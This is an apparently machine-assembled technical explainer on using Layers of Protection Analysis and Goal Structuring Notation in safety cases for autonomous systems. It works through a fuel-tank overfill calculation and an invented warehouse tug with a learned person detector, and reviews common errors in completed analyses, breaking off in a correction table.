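# Layers of Protection Analysis and Goal Structuring Notation in Safety Arguments for Autonomous Systems

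## What an argument over layered safeguards has to show

Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) is a method for estimating how often a dangerous event will happen despite several safeguards. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram the argument that a system is safe enough, showing the claims and the evidence for them. Both date from the 1990s, LOPA from chemical companies and GSN from a university computer science department. Driverless vehicles and mobile robots usually have several safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether they suffice, which is the problem both methods address. A newer problem is that some of the safeguards, and often the machine's ordinary driving, now depend on machine learning, and nobody can fully specify what the learned part should do.

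### Hazards, safeguards and safety cases

A childminder has a pond in the garden. The deep water is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm. The hazardous event, the specific occurrence everyone wants to prevent, is a child falling in. Risk combines how likely the event is with how bad the result would be. Here the result would be so bad that the likelihood has to be very small. The childminder has fitted two safeguards: a fence with a self-closing gate, and a steel grille over the water.

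To judge whether a garden pond is safe, an inspector needs to know more than that it has a grille over the water and a gate. The grille has to bear a child's weight, the gate has to latch nearly every time, and the two must not fail for the same reason. If the gardener props the gate open and lifts the grille on the same afternoon to clean the pond, both safeguards are gone at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and multiplying the safeguards' separate chances of failing would badly underestimate the risk. An "independent protection layer" is a safeguard that can stop the hazardous event by itself and whose failure doesn't depend on what started the trouble (the initiating event) or on the other layers being counted.

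Suppose the childminder now puts together a file for the inspector, with the grille's load test, a log of gate checks and a page explaining why these make the garden safe enough for toddlers. That file is a small safety case, which McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for one stated purpose in one stated setting. The purpose and setting matter because a fence that stops a two-year-old may not stop a nine-year-old. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* accordingly warns that "acceptably safe" is a weaker claim than "acceptably safe to operate" within a stated concept of use.

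The inspector needs to know whether the safeguards are enough and, separately, why anyone should believe the answer. To judge whether they are enough, an analyst can use LOPA. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event occurs, multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails, and compares the result with a target, which is the highest acceptable frequency. An engineer then uses GSN to justify the answer by showing which evidence supports each claim, and under what assumptions.

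An argument over layered safeguards has to show that each layer can stop the event, that it fails as rarely as the calculation assumes, and that the layers do not fail together. It also has to show that all this holds in the place where people will use the system. A LOPA result is only as good as the figures that went into it, and each figure, such as how often a gate fails to latch, is a claim that needs support. A GSN diagram can be orderly and still contain nothing about how much protection is enough. The Ministry of Defence cautions that a poorly applied diagram may give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that a reader will find it harder to spot what an argument omits than to check what it contains.

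### Where the two methods came from

Chemical plants had layers of protection such as relief valves, alarms, automatic shutdowns and blast walls long before LOPA, but there was no agreed way to decide how many were enough. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on the method, people sometimes decided by emotional appeal, or by "the loudness or persistence of an individual". An industry code of the late 1980s listed "sufficient layers of protection" as part of good safety management, and the Center's 1993 guidelines on automation outlined a way to work out how reliable an automatic shutdown needed to be. Several companies then developed the idea separately. At a conference in Atlanta in October 1997, their engineers agreed that the method needed a book, and in 1998 the Center assembled a team from a dozen firms to write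 it.

Some early users of LOPA wanted to avoid buying safeguards they thought unnecessary. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes draft standards that would have imposed a minimum reliability on automatic shutdowns with little regard for the other protection a plant already had. LOPA gave engineers grounds to object. From the start, then, people have used the method to argue that a plant had enough protection as well as to discover that it had too little. Bridges and Dowell, principal authors of the 2001 textbook, think that analysts have probably carried out several million LOPAs since. They claim only that, if analysts follow the rules, the result should be right to within an order of magnitude, for one cause and one consequence at a time.

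GSN grew out of dissatisfaction with safety cases written almost entirely as narrative text, which the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* describes as usually unclear and poorly structured. Researchers at York first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases. Their industrial partners needed to see the reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with techniques for breaking a system's goals into smaller goals. Early trials at firms such as Rolls-Royce gave promising but inconsistent results, partly because the notation had no settled definition yet.

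Tim Kelly, who had joined York as a research student in 1994, supplied one in his 1998 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, along with a step-by-step method. (Some reference lists date the thesis 1999; 1988 is a misprint.) A group of companies published the first GSN standard in November 2011. York wrote its account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, so the account is not neutral, but it lists specific uses, including air traffic management, medical devices and the driverless pods at Heathrow's Terminal 5. It also cites a software supplier's report that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN.

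### Who asks for a safety case in 2026

For autonomous systems, a safety case has gone from good practice to something close to an entry requirement, at least on public roads.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories, is the broadest voluntary standard for evaluating autonomous products. It sets out what a developer's safety case must address but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. McDermid and colleagues note that its publisher intended it for use across different industries. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are specific to road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI inside vehicles and includes guidance on building an assurance argument for it. ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the automated driving system as a whole, from design through to validation, and treats the safety case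 as part of that work. The first is a "publicly available specification" and the second a "technical specification". ISO issues these instead of full international standards for fields that have not yet settled, and reviews them after a few years.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles after deployment, and demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the two legal texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the second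 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Both texts rest on the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before adoption, explained that manufacturers would have to submit claims, arguments and supporting evidence for review, rather than follow a fixed set of test procedures. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the adopted version the same way. Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News gave roughly a month after adoption, while a summary attached to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The treaty behind UN Regulations gives member countries six months to object, so January seems more likely for No.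 185.

Before the UN vote, Great Britain opened a route for vehicles with no safety driver through the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance published on 31 March. One of the conditions is a documented safety case. The Department wants "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the driving system meets its requirements and is free from unreasonable risk to its users and to other people on the road. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) describes how officials check this, with a review of the safety case followed by confirmatory testing on roads, on tracks and in simulation, and then a visit to inspect how the operator runs the service. The rules on permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, and the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due to take effect from late 2027.

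The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under these rules, authorities assess the manufacturer's documented safety concept and audit its safety management, which is close to a safety case in substance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules with effect from 24 March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment added provisions for self-parking cars and lifted the cap on how many such cars a manufacturer could have approved.

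### The warehouse tug

None of these road rules covers a machine that never leaves a warehouse, though UL 4600 could be applied to one. Such a machine makes a good worked example because it is simple. The example that follows is invented, and any figures given for it later are illustrative.

An electric tug with no rider tows carts of goods between a warehouse's loading dock and its storage aisles, and people on foot cross its route all day. Software processes each image from a forward-facing camera and makes the tug brake when it finds a person in the way. This person detector is a learned component, which means that its behaviour comes from machine learning on a large set of example images rather than from rules written by a programmer. A laser scanner works separately. It is a conventional safety device that measures the distance to whatever lies ahead and stops the tug if anything is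 too close, whether a person or a pallet. The hazardous event is the tug striking a person. The tug's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, is inside this warehouse, on a dry floor and under the usual lights.

The pond example gives reason to doubt that the tug's two nominal safeguards should count as two. Both stop the tug through the same wheels on the same floor, and dust from one torn sack could coat both the camera lens and the scanner window. The detector also may not be a layer of protection at all. If braking for people is simply part of how the tug drives, then a missed person is the initiating event and the scanner is the only layer left. An analyst who treats the detector's failure as the initiating event and also credits the detector as a layer of protection has counted it twice.

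Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes a real machine of this kind, a small Siemens rover with automatic braking. It used ultrasonic sensors to measure distance and a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. Another component combined the two kinds of reading, so a fault there could corrupt both. The tug's scanner avoids this weakness because it can stop the tug without relying on the camera's software. Zeller counted unintended stops as a hazard, as well as collisions, so a safeguard that triggers too readily can itself create a hazard.

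### Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

Engineers can state the scanner's requirement in one sentence: it must stop the tug if anything comes within a set distance. The detector's requirement, to find every person in the tug's path, is just as short, but somebody then has to define what counts as a person in an image. A worker crouching behind a cart presumably counts, as does one whose upper body is hidden by the box they are carrying, or a pair of legs under a half-raised shutter. No such list is ever complete, so developers supply thousands of labelled pictures and train the network to fit them. Zeller calls this "specification by example". The engineer thinks in terms of people, while the network computes on pixels. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024), a report on a seminar of safety and machine-learning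 specialists, describes this difference as a "semantic gap" that for many complex systems may close only through repeated rounds of testing and revising the requirements. The safety case's top claim, that the detector meets its requirement, means little if the requirement is only a set of examples.

The second difficulty is that learned components have an additional way to fail. A scanner fails when something in it breaks or when its designers made a mistake. The detector can fail in those ways too, but it can also miss a person while working exactly as built, because the scene was unlike anything in its training images. In the terms of the automotive standard ISO 21448, the detector has a functional insufficiency, a weakness that may lie dormant for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun through an open dock door, turns it into hazardous behaviour.

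This matters for LOPA because the calculation needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard fails when called upon. A worn valve may stick on one occasion and open on the next, and test records can be used to estimate how often it sticks. Most detectors of this kind, once trained, give the same output for the same image every time, so their PFD is mainly the share of real situations that are of a kind they miss. That share changes when the lighting, the uniforms or the stock on the shelves change, even if the detector stays the same. Zeller, presenting in 2023, had no method for quantifying these insufficiencies and left this as an open point.

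A third difficulty, which bears more on GSN, is splitting a learned system into parts that an argument can make claims about. The usual way to argue for something complicated is to make a claim about each part and attach evidence to each claim. That works for a brake controller, whose modules have separate jobs that an engineer can describe. Zeller lists learned systems as hard to break down into blocks that humans understand, and the detector may have no separate part for handling legs, or partly hidden people, that anyone could make a claim about. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that engineers use well-tested models of how ordinary hardware and software fail to decide what to test, and that nothing comparable exists yet for learned models. They conclude that this restricts learned models to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept.

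Opinions differ on how much of the older practice still applies. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers need to supplement them. The seminar's participants thought that in one respect it should not matter much that one component is learned, because safety belongs to the whole system. But they also thought that the reliance on data called for changes to how engineers develop and assure the system. They saw a practical solution in controlled places such as factories, where a safety function with no AI in it can limit what the learned part can do. The tug's laser scanner is one such safeguard. The participants doubted that this approach would carry over easily to open environments, since a car that stopped for every object within a few metres would never get through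 a city.

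## How to carry out a layers of protection analysis

Whether the tug's laser scanner provides enough protection depends on how often the tug needs it and how often it fails. LOPA combines these two numbers with a few others in one calculation. The steps are easier to follow for a petrol tank than for a robot.

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed. The vapour spread, ignited and exploded, and the fire burned for several days. The task group that followed up the accident recommended that fuel depots use LOPA to work out how reliable their overfill protection had to be. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published detailed instructions in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) on behalf of a group of regulators, companies and trade unions. Chambers (2020), who had helped to write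 the instructions, works through a LOPA for a tank like the one at Buncefield in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. His figures are typical of the company studies he had reviewed over twenty years, but neither he nor HSE endorses them for use elsewhere.

Before a LOPA, a team has to identify the hazards, often with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which people who know the plant go through it piece by piece and ask what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a pressure rose. LOPA is then used to quantify the risk of the scenarios that look serious enough to need it. A team should carry out this step too. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft of the process industry's safety standard, which calls for an operator, a maintenance technician and a risk specialist alongside the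 engineers and managers. HSE wants the team to include people who know how the work is actually done, since that may differ from what the designer or the site's managers intended.

### The hazardous event and its target

The team begins by stating one hazardous event. Chambers's event is an overfill that leads to an explosion like Buncefield's. A petrol spill on a windy day, when the vapour disperses, does not count, so the calculation has to include the weather. If he had chosen the overfill itself, he would not have needed to include the weather, but he would have needed a looser target, because most overfills do not end in an explosion.

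The target frequency depends on how bad the event is. A training course by the consultancy Kenexis, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, gives a typical company scale: once in 10,000 years for a severe injury, once in 100,000 years for a death, and once in a million years for several deaths. HSE's scale for major accidents uses bands instead of single values. An event that would kill one person is "broadly acceptable" if it happens less than once in 100,000 years. For an event that would kill 11 to 50 people, the threshold is once in ten million years. Above those thresholds, up to once in 10,000 years, the risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Chambers set his target at once in ten million years, or 10⁻⁷ a year, because the explosion could harm the public outside the depot.

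Under the ALARP principle, which comes from British law, a company must take a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021), the company divides the cost by the benefit and may leave the measure out if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". The factor starts at 1 and rises with the size of the risk.

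In an invented example, a measure cuts the frequency of a fatal accident from once in 1,000 years to once in 10,000, which prevents 0.0009 deaths a year. HSE's checklist put the value of preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so the benefit is worth about £1,200 a year, or £12,000 over ten years. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to be willing to spend £36,000. Tiusanen and colleagues add that nobody may use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

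A company could meet a fixed target and still be passing up a cheap improvement, so meeting the target does not show that the risk is ALARP. In HSE's procedure, the team compares the risk with the target, then asks whether the risk is ALARP and looks for further measures if it is not. Chambers recommends setting the target at a level that is ALARP.

Tiusanen and colleagues describe two other ways to set a target, both from the railways. The first requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an existing system that people accept. The second starts from the lowest natural death rate in developed countries, that of children aged 5 to 15, about 2 in 10,000 a year. No single technical system may add more than 5% to that rate, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for any one person. For a driverless machine that replaces a driven one, the comparison with an existing system looks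 more natural, but it only works if somebody has counted the driven machine's accidents.

Whichever way a company chooses, it should check what the target covers. Ten tugs that each just meet a target for one tug will together hit people at ten times the target rate. Similarly, HSE says the total risk from a depot with ten or more tanks may need a separate assessment.

### Initiating events

The team then lists everything that could start the trouble. Chambers has five initiating events for the tank:

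- the level gauge sticks or reads low;
- an operator opens the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full;
- somebody miscalculates how much free space the tank has;
- the ship delivering the petrol pumps more than agreed;
- the tank's inlet valve fails to close.

HSE sorts initiating causes into equipment failures, human failures and external events, and wants the people who fill the tanks to help list them. Missing a cause is worse than getting a number slightly wrong, because no later step in the calculation will reveal the omission.

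Each initiating event needs a yearly frequency. For a human error, this is the chance of the error on each occasion multiplied by the number of occasions a year. Chambers estimates that operators line up the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, and the depot fills the tank 50 times a year, which gives 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years. For equipment, the team uses a failure rate, preferably from the site's own records. HSE requires the team to assume that a control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) if it does not conform to BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, even if its record looks better.

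An analyst may also reduce the frequency of equipment failures to account for "time at risk". A tank can overflow only while somebody is filling it, and 50 fillings of 24 hours take up 1,200 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 0.137 of it. Chambers multiplies the frequencies of gauge and valve failure by this fraction, but not the frequencies of human errors, which already include the number of fillings. To use this reduction, the depot must show that the gauge was working when the filling began, since a gauge that broke unnoticed last week would be broken for the whole of today's filling.

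### Which safeguards earn credit

Most plants have more safeguards than a LOPA will credit. HSE's guidance has three tests, and a safeguard must pass all of them.

A protection layer must be effective, meaning it can detect the problem, decide what to do and do it in time, without help from another layer. A sensor that sounds an alarm counts as a layer only when combined with someone who hears the alarm and has a way to stop the flow. Kenexis suggests that an operator needs about 20 minutes to respond.

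A protection layer must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. In the simplest form of LOPA, a shared sensor, valve or person is enough to disqualify it.

A protection layer must also be auditable, so that somebody can test it, keep records and show that it still works as well as it did when new. When the layer is a person, this means training records and observed drills, and HSE asks for some equivalent of the functional test that hardware would get.

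The draft standard that Frederickson reproduces also requires a layer to cut the risk at least tenfold. Kenexis does not count training or preventive maintenance as layers. They can make an initiating event less frequent, but they cannot stop it once it has begun.

Chambers credits the tank with three layers. A high-level alarm prompts the control-room operator to stop the transfer. A second operator, in the field, checks the level at set intervals. An automatic trip, with its own level sensor, shuts off the flow if the level goes higher still. Because the alarm and the trip do not conform to BS EN 61511, neither can be credited with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1. Chambers also gives the field check a PFD of 0.1.

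However, the alarm takes its reading from the level gauge. If the gauge has stuck at three-quarters full, the tank will overflow without the alarm sounding. So when the initiating event is a failed gauge, the alarm's PFD is 1, meaning it is certain to fail, and the analyst gives it no credit. The same applies when the inlet valve has failed, because the operator would respond to the alarm by trying to close that valve, and it will not shut. HSE states both rules explicitly. It also warns that an operator who has already failed to stop the filling may not respond reliably to the alarm.

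The analyst therefore has to decide for each initiating event how much credit to give a safeguard. The alarm reduces the risk tenfold when a ship pumps too much, but does nothing when the gauge fails. Frederickson's chemical reactor example has the same pattern. The steam control counts as a layer when the cooling water fails. It doesn't count when its own failure is the initiating event, so the calculated frequency is ten times higher.

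Absolute independence is a demanding rule, and HSE allows a more detailed kind of LOPA in which independence need only be "sufficient", provided that the team analyses how each part can fail. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) recommends using a fault tree instead of LOPA when the layers share parts to a degree that can't be ignored. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back through every combination of failures that could cause it, and it can count a shared part once. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that a plant's control and safety systems may be independent with respect to ordinary breakdowns, but that this assumption no longer holds once the analysis includes cyber attacks.

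### Conditional modifiers

Conditional modifiers are the probabilities of conditions, other than safeguard failures, that must hold for an initiating event to cause harm. In Chambers's example, the air must be calm enough for a large vapour cloud to form, which has a probability of 0.03 according to weather records for his fictitious site. The cloud must also ignite late, after it has grown, which he gives a probability of 0.8. Finally, somebody must be within reach of the blast, which he treats as certain. The combined probability is 0.03 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.024.

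Modifiers need as much scrutiny as safeguards. The calm-weather figure alone reduces the result by a factor of 33, more than any of the three layers does, and depot staff cannot test or maintain the weather as they can a safeguard. HSE applies the same three tests to modifiers as to layers, and independence is the easiest to get wrong. For example, a team might claim that people are rarely near the tank, but if the procedure for a suspected leak sends an operator to look, the overflow itself brings someone into the danger area.

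### The calculation

For each initiating event, the analyst multiplies its frequency by the modifiers and by the PFDs of the layers that earned credit. Adding up the results gives the frequency of the hazardous event:

F = Σᵢ fᵢ × (mᵢ₁ × mᵢ₂ × …) × (PFDᵢ₁ × PFDᵢ₂ × …)

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of initiating event i after any discount for time at risk, the m terms are its conditional modifiers, and the PFD terms are for the layers that protect against it. Chambers sets out the calculation with one row for each initiating event.

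| Initiating event | Frequency a year | Time at risk | Modifiers | Alarm | Field check | Trip | Result a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wrong tank lined up | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ship pumps too much | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
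| Inlet valve fails to close | 0.02 | 0.137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **Total** | | | | | | | **2.19 × 10⁻⁵** |

The total is about one explosion in 46,000 years, and the target was one in ten million years. Dividing the target by the total gives 0.00456, the highest PFD that one additional safeguard could have and still meet the target. This corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 220.

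Engineers usually translate such a figure into a safety integrity level (SIL). The bands for safeguards that people seldom need are as follows.

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank needs a SIL 2 safeguard. The specification should state the PFD as well as the level, because SIL 2 covers a wide range of PFDs. A device with a PFD of 0.009 would qualify but leave the depot at about twice its target. Jahanian notes that a higher level, besides lowering the PFD, typically brings more sophisticated hardware and stricter rules for engineering, operation and maintenance.

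The depot must add the new safeguard to the three existing layers. If it upgraded its old trip instead, it would lose the tenfold credit already taken for that trip, and the replacement would need a PFD of 0.000456, which is SIL 3.

Chambers wrote his paper because many analysts do not add up the rows. They take one initiating event from one line of a HAZOP, or they calculate each event separately and design for the worst. The worst row here is 6.00 × 10⁻⁶, which needs a PFD of only 0.0167, or SIL 1, to meet the target. A safeguard that just met this figure would leave the total at 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year, nearly four times the target. The practice follows the worksheet in the 2001 textbook, which has space for a single cause. But any of five causes can fill the tank, and a target for the explosion has to cover them all. Chambers allows that the worst row sometimes comes close to the right answer,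 but an analyst can't know this without doing the sum.

An assessor could reasonably question one of his credits. The field operator who finds the level too high stops the flow by setting off the automatic trip, so the field check and the trip rely on the same equipment to shut off the flow. Under HSE's strict rule, they would count as one layer. The total would then be ten times higher, and the depot would need SIL 3.

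Small judgements can move a result by a whole level, so HSE asks for a sensitivity analysis, in which the team varies its main assumptions to see how much the result changes. HSE also asks for a record that an outsider can follow, with a reason for every figure. Reviewers of the early studies after Buncefield found many figures given without a reason.

### The tug

The tug's calculation, shown here with illustrative figures, has the same form but fewer terms. Suppose that 100 times a year somebody crosses so close in front of the moving tug that it will hit them unless it brakes or they get out of the way. The person detector misses 1 in 100 of these people, and the scanner's PFD is 0.01. When neither stops the tug, the person fails to step clear 1 time in 10.

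The initiating event is a missed person, and its frequency is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. The scanner is the only layer, and the failure to step clear is a conditional modifier:

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 strikes a year

That is one strike in a thousand years. The target is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand years, so the tug needs a further tenfold reduction. The warehouse could add a layer with a PFD of 0.1, which is the bottom of SIL 1, or mark a separate walkway to cut close crossings from 100 a year to 10. A detector that missed only 1 person in 1,000 would also meet the target on paper, but only if someone could produce evidence for that rate. As Tiusanen and colleagues point out, people can use LOPA to compare such options but not to find them.

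Crediting the detector as a layer too would count it twice, because its miss rate was already used to reduce 100 crossings a year to one dangerous event. An analyst who multiplies by 0.01 again gets 0.00001 strikes a year, which is a tenth of the target and makes the missing safeguard seem unnecessary. The analyst could legitimately make the crossing the initiating event, at 100 a year, and enter the detector once as something that might fail, but the result would still be 0.001 strikes a year.

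A full analysis needs more than one row. Worn brakes could also cause the tug to hit somebody, and the scanner would get no credit in that row because it stops the tug through the same brakes. Each added row raises the total further above 0.001.

The modifier is also less reliable than it looks. People in general might fail to step clear one time in ten, but the calculation needs the figure for people the detector has missed. A worker half hidden behind a large box, for instance, may not see the tug over it. If people in that position failed to step clear half the time, there would be 0.005 strikes a year and the gap would be fiftyfold.

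The target also depends on a judgement about how severe the harm would be. Kenexis's scale sets it at 0.0001 a year for a severe injury. If the tug were heavy enough to kill someone, the target would be 0.00001 a year, and the missing risk reduction would be a factor of 100.

A PFD may be the wrong measure for a safeguard on a moving machine. Tiusanen and colleagues explain that it suits demands that come once a year or less, whereas two vehicles might meet at an intersection every hour. For more frequent demands, engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which has its own SIL bands. The tug's scanner is on the borderline, with one demand a year.

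In a much busier warehouse, the detector might miss somebody every day, and multiplying the number of misses by the scanner's PFD can then give far too high a result. With a PFD of 0.01, 365 misses a year give 3.65 occasions a year on which nothing stops the tug. But if the PFD comes from hidden faults that a yearly test would find, 0.01 means roughly one fault in fifty years, which lies undiscovered for six months on average. With a miss every day, the tug would fail to stop for somebody within a day or so of the fault. If the warehouse then took the tug out of service, there would be about one such occasion in fifty years, so the multiplication gives a figure nearly 200 times too high. The busier warehouse is still in a worse position than one where the detector misses somebody once a year, because the yearly test hardly helps when a person in the tug's path will usually encounter the fault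 first.

### Published uses on automated machines

Published uses of LOPA on machines that drive themselves are few, and the ones that use its name tend to stop before the arithmetic.

Brosque and Halder's *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* describes how SafeAI, a Californian company that converts construction and mining vehicles to drive themselves, analysed a haul truck at its own test site. The company first looked for control actions that would be unsafe if they were missing, wrong or badly timed. One was the truck failing to stop for an obstacle, which could happen if, for example, its perception software did not identify the obstacle. For the layers of protection analysis (LOPA), the company listed three layers: site procedures and regulations, a remote stop, and the truck's perception.

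Brosque and Halder say that the layers should be independent of each other, but they give no initiating frequencies, PFDs or target, so there are no figures to multiply. Some of the layers would also fail HSE's tests. Site procedures can make dangerous encounters rarer by keeping people away from the truck, but they cannot stop an encounter once it begins. Perception cannot be a layer against its own failure. That leaves the remote stop, which depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. The truck should begin to stop 20 metres from an obstacle, and at the site's speed limit of 15 miles an hour it covers that distance in about three seconds. Sammarco (2007), in *Programmable electronic and hardwired emergency shutdown systems*, concluded that an emergency shutdown that a person has to operate can reach only SIL 1, whatever technology it uses. Even SIL 1 seems too high a rating when the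 person has about three seconds to react. The framework may still be useful for organising a company's safety work, which is its main purpose, but it does not show that the truck has enough protection.

Mining guidance has included LOPA since at least 2005. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco, 2005), written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, covers processor-controlled mining machines and has a section on LOPA with a basic worked example. ISO 17757:2019, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, names LOPA in an annex. According to Tiusanen and colleagues, the annex lists it among methods for identifying hazards, although hazards are identified by other methods before LOPA begins. Their own report, part of a project on automated port vehicles, explains LOPA through a generic example with three layers but does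 not apply it to a port vehicle.

In *Functional safety fault tree analysis of a model autonomous haulage system*, Miller (2020) determined the maximum tolerable risk for driverless mining trucks, the likelihood of an event and the safety systems needed to reduce that likelihood. He used a fault tree, which Jahanian recommends where safeguards share parts, as they do on most vehicles, where every safeguard that works by stopping the vehicle relies on the same brakes.

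## Errors found in completed analyses and how to check for them

Too few LOPAs of driverless machines have been published to show which errors are common. Fuel depots offer better evidence, because after Buncefield their operators sent LOPAs to HSE, which passed 15 of them to its own laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven of these in detail and tabulates figures from all 15. The reviewers had only the documents, so they warn that some of their criticisms may be mistaken. The review is therefore better evidence of how well analysts justified their figures than of how safe the tanks were.

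### What the 2009 review found

The most common fault was that analysts copied values from the example tables in BS EN 61511 without showing that they suited the site. One company used figures from a worked example in an official report on Buncefield, but those figures were fictitious and meant only to demonstrate the method. None of the 15 studies explained how the team had identified its initiating events, so a reader could not tell whether any were missing. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied only one figure.

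Some analysts split an initiating event into steps and multiplied the chances of error. "Company A" (the review removes real names) did this for a ship that delivers too much ethanol. There were 14 deliveries a year. The company put the chance that a ship carried more than its paperwork showed at 0.001, the chance that an outside checker missed this at 0.001, and the chance that the tank operator missed it too at 0.1:

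14 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

That is once in about 700,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. The company may also have counted the operator's monitoring twice, the second time as a protection layer.

Company B, a petrol depot, had used a formal method for estimating human error. Its initiating events totalled 11.8 a year, compared with 0.000235 for Company A's ethanol. Company B made more transfers, 192 a year, but its rate per transfer was still more than 3,000 times higher. Chambers and colleagues thought Company A's figures were too low and Company B's possibly too high. Asking the people who fill the tanks how often these events happen would have been an easy way to check both.

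Company B took credit for vapour and liquid detectors it had not yet installed, which cut the estimated chance of a spill going unnoticed from 0.75 to 0.019. It also counted two alarm layers that shared a controller, and used reliability data from a different model of controller. When the reviewers put in values they considered more realistic, the calculated frequency rose from 0.000379 to 0.008 a year, and the depot needed a SIL 3 safeguard instead of SIL 2.

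Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent, often because two layers relied on the same level gauge or controller. The operators running a transfer were also commonly the people who had to respond to its alarms.

### Finding the faults in Company G's analysis

Company G stored a liquid similar to petrol in two tanks, which it filled by pipeline from a processing plant. Its analysis had these entries.

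| Type | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Operator fails to monitor the level | 0.05 a year |
| Initiating event | Level instrument fails | 0.2 a year |
| Initiating event | Automatic gauging system fails | 0.5 a year |
| Initiating event | Inlet valve fails | 0.2 a year |
| Modifier | Ignition | 0.4 |
| Modifier | Person in the area | 1 |
| Modifier | Staff training | 0.2 |
| Modifier | Fire alarm and emergency procedures | 0.5 |
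| Layer | Manual shutdown from the control room | 0.4 |
| Layer | Gauge alarm and operator response | 0.3 |
| Layer | Automatic valve trip | 0.42 |

The initiating event frequencies add up to 0.95 a year, the modifiers multiply to 0.04, and the layers multiply to 0.0504. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.0019 a year, or about once in 520 years. Company G never stated its target, but the reviewers inferred that it was about one in a million.

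The modifiers for training and the fire alarm do not belong in the calculation. The frequency of operator error should already include any benefit from training, and a fire alarm does not prevent the fire. Removing both modifiers raises the result tenfold.

Company G's credit for the alarm is double counting. The alarm depends on the gauging system, as it does on Chambers's tank, yet Company G counted that system's failure as an initiating event and then credited the alarm with stopping the resulting overfill. The same objection applies when the level instrument has failed or the operator has failed to watch the level. Crediting the alarm is valid only in the inlet valve row.

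The manual shutdown has a similar weakness, although Chambers and colleagues do not emphasize it. An operator will press the button only if they know the tank is overfilling, and a stuck gauge would not show that. Recalculating from the company's own entries gives the following.

| Cumulative correction | Result a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0019 | 520 years |
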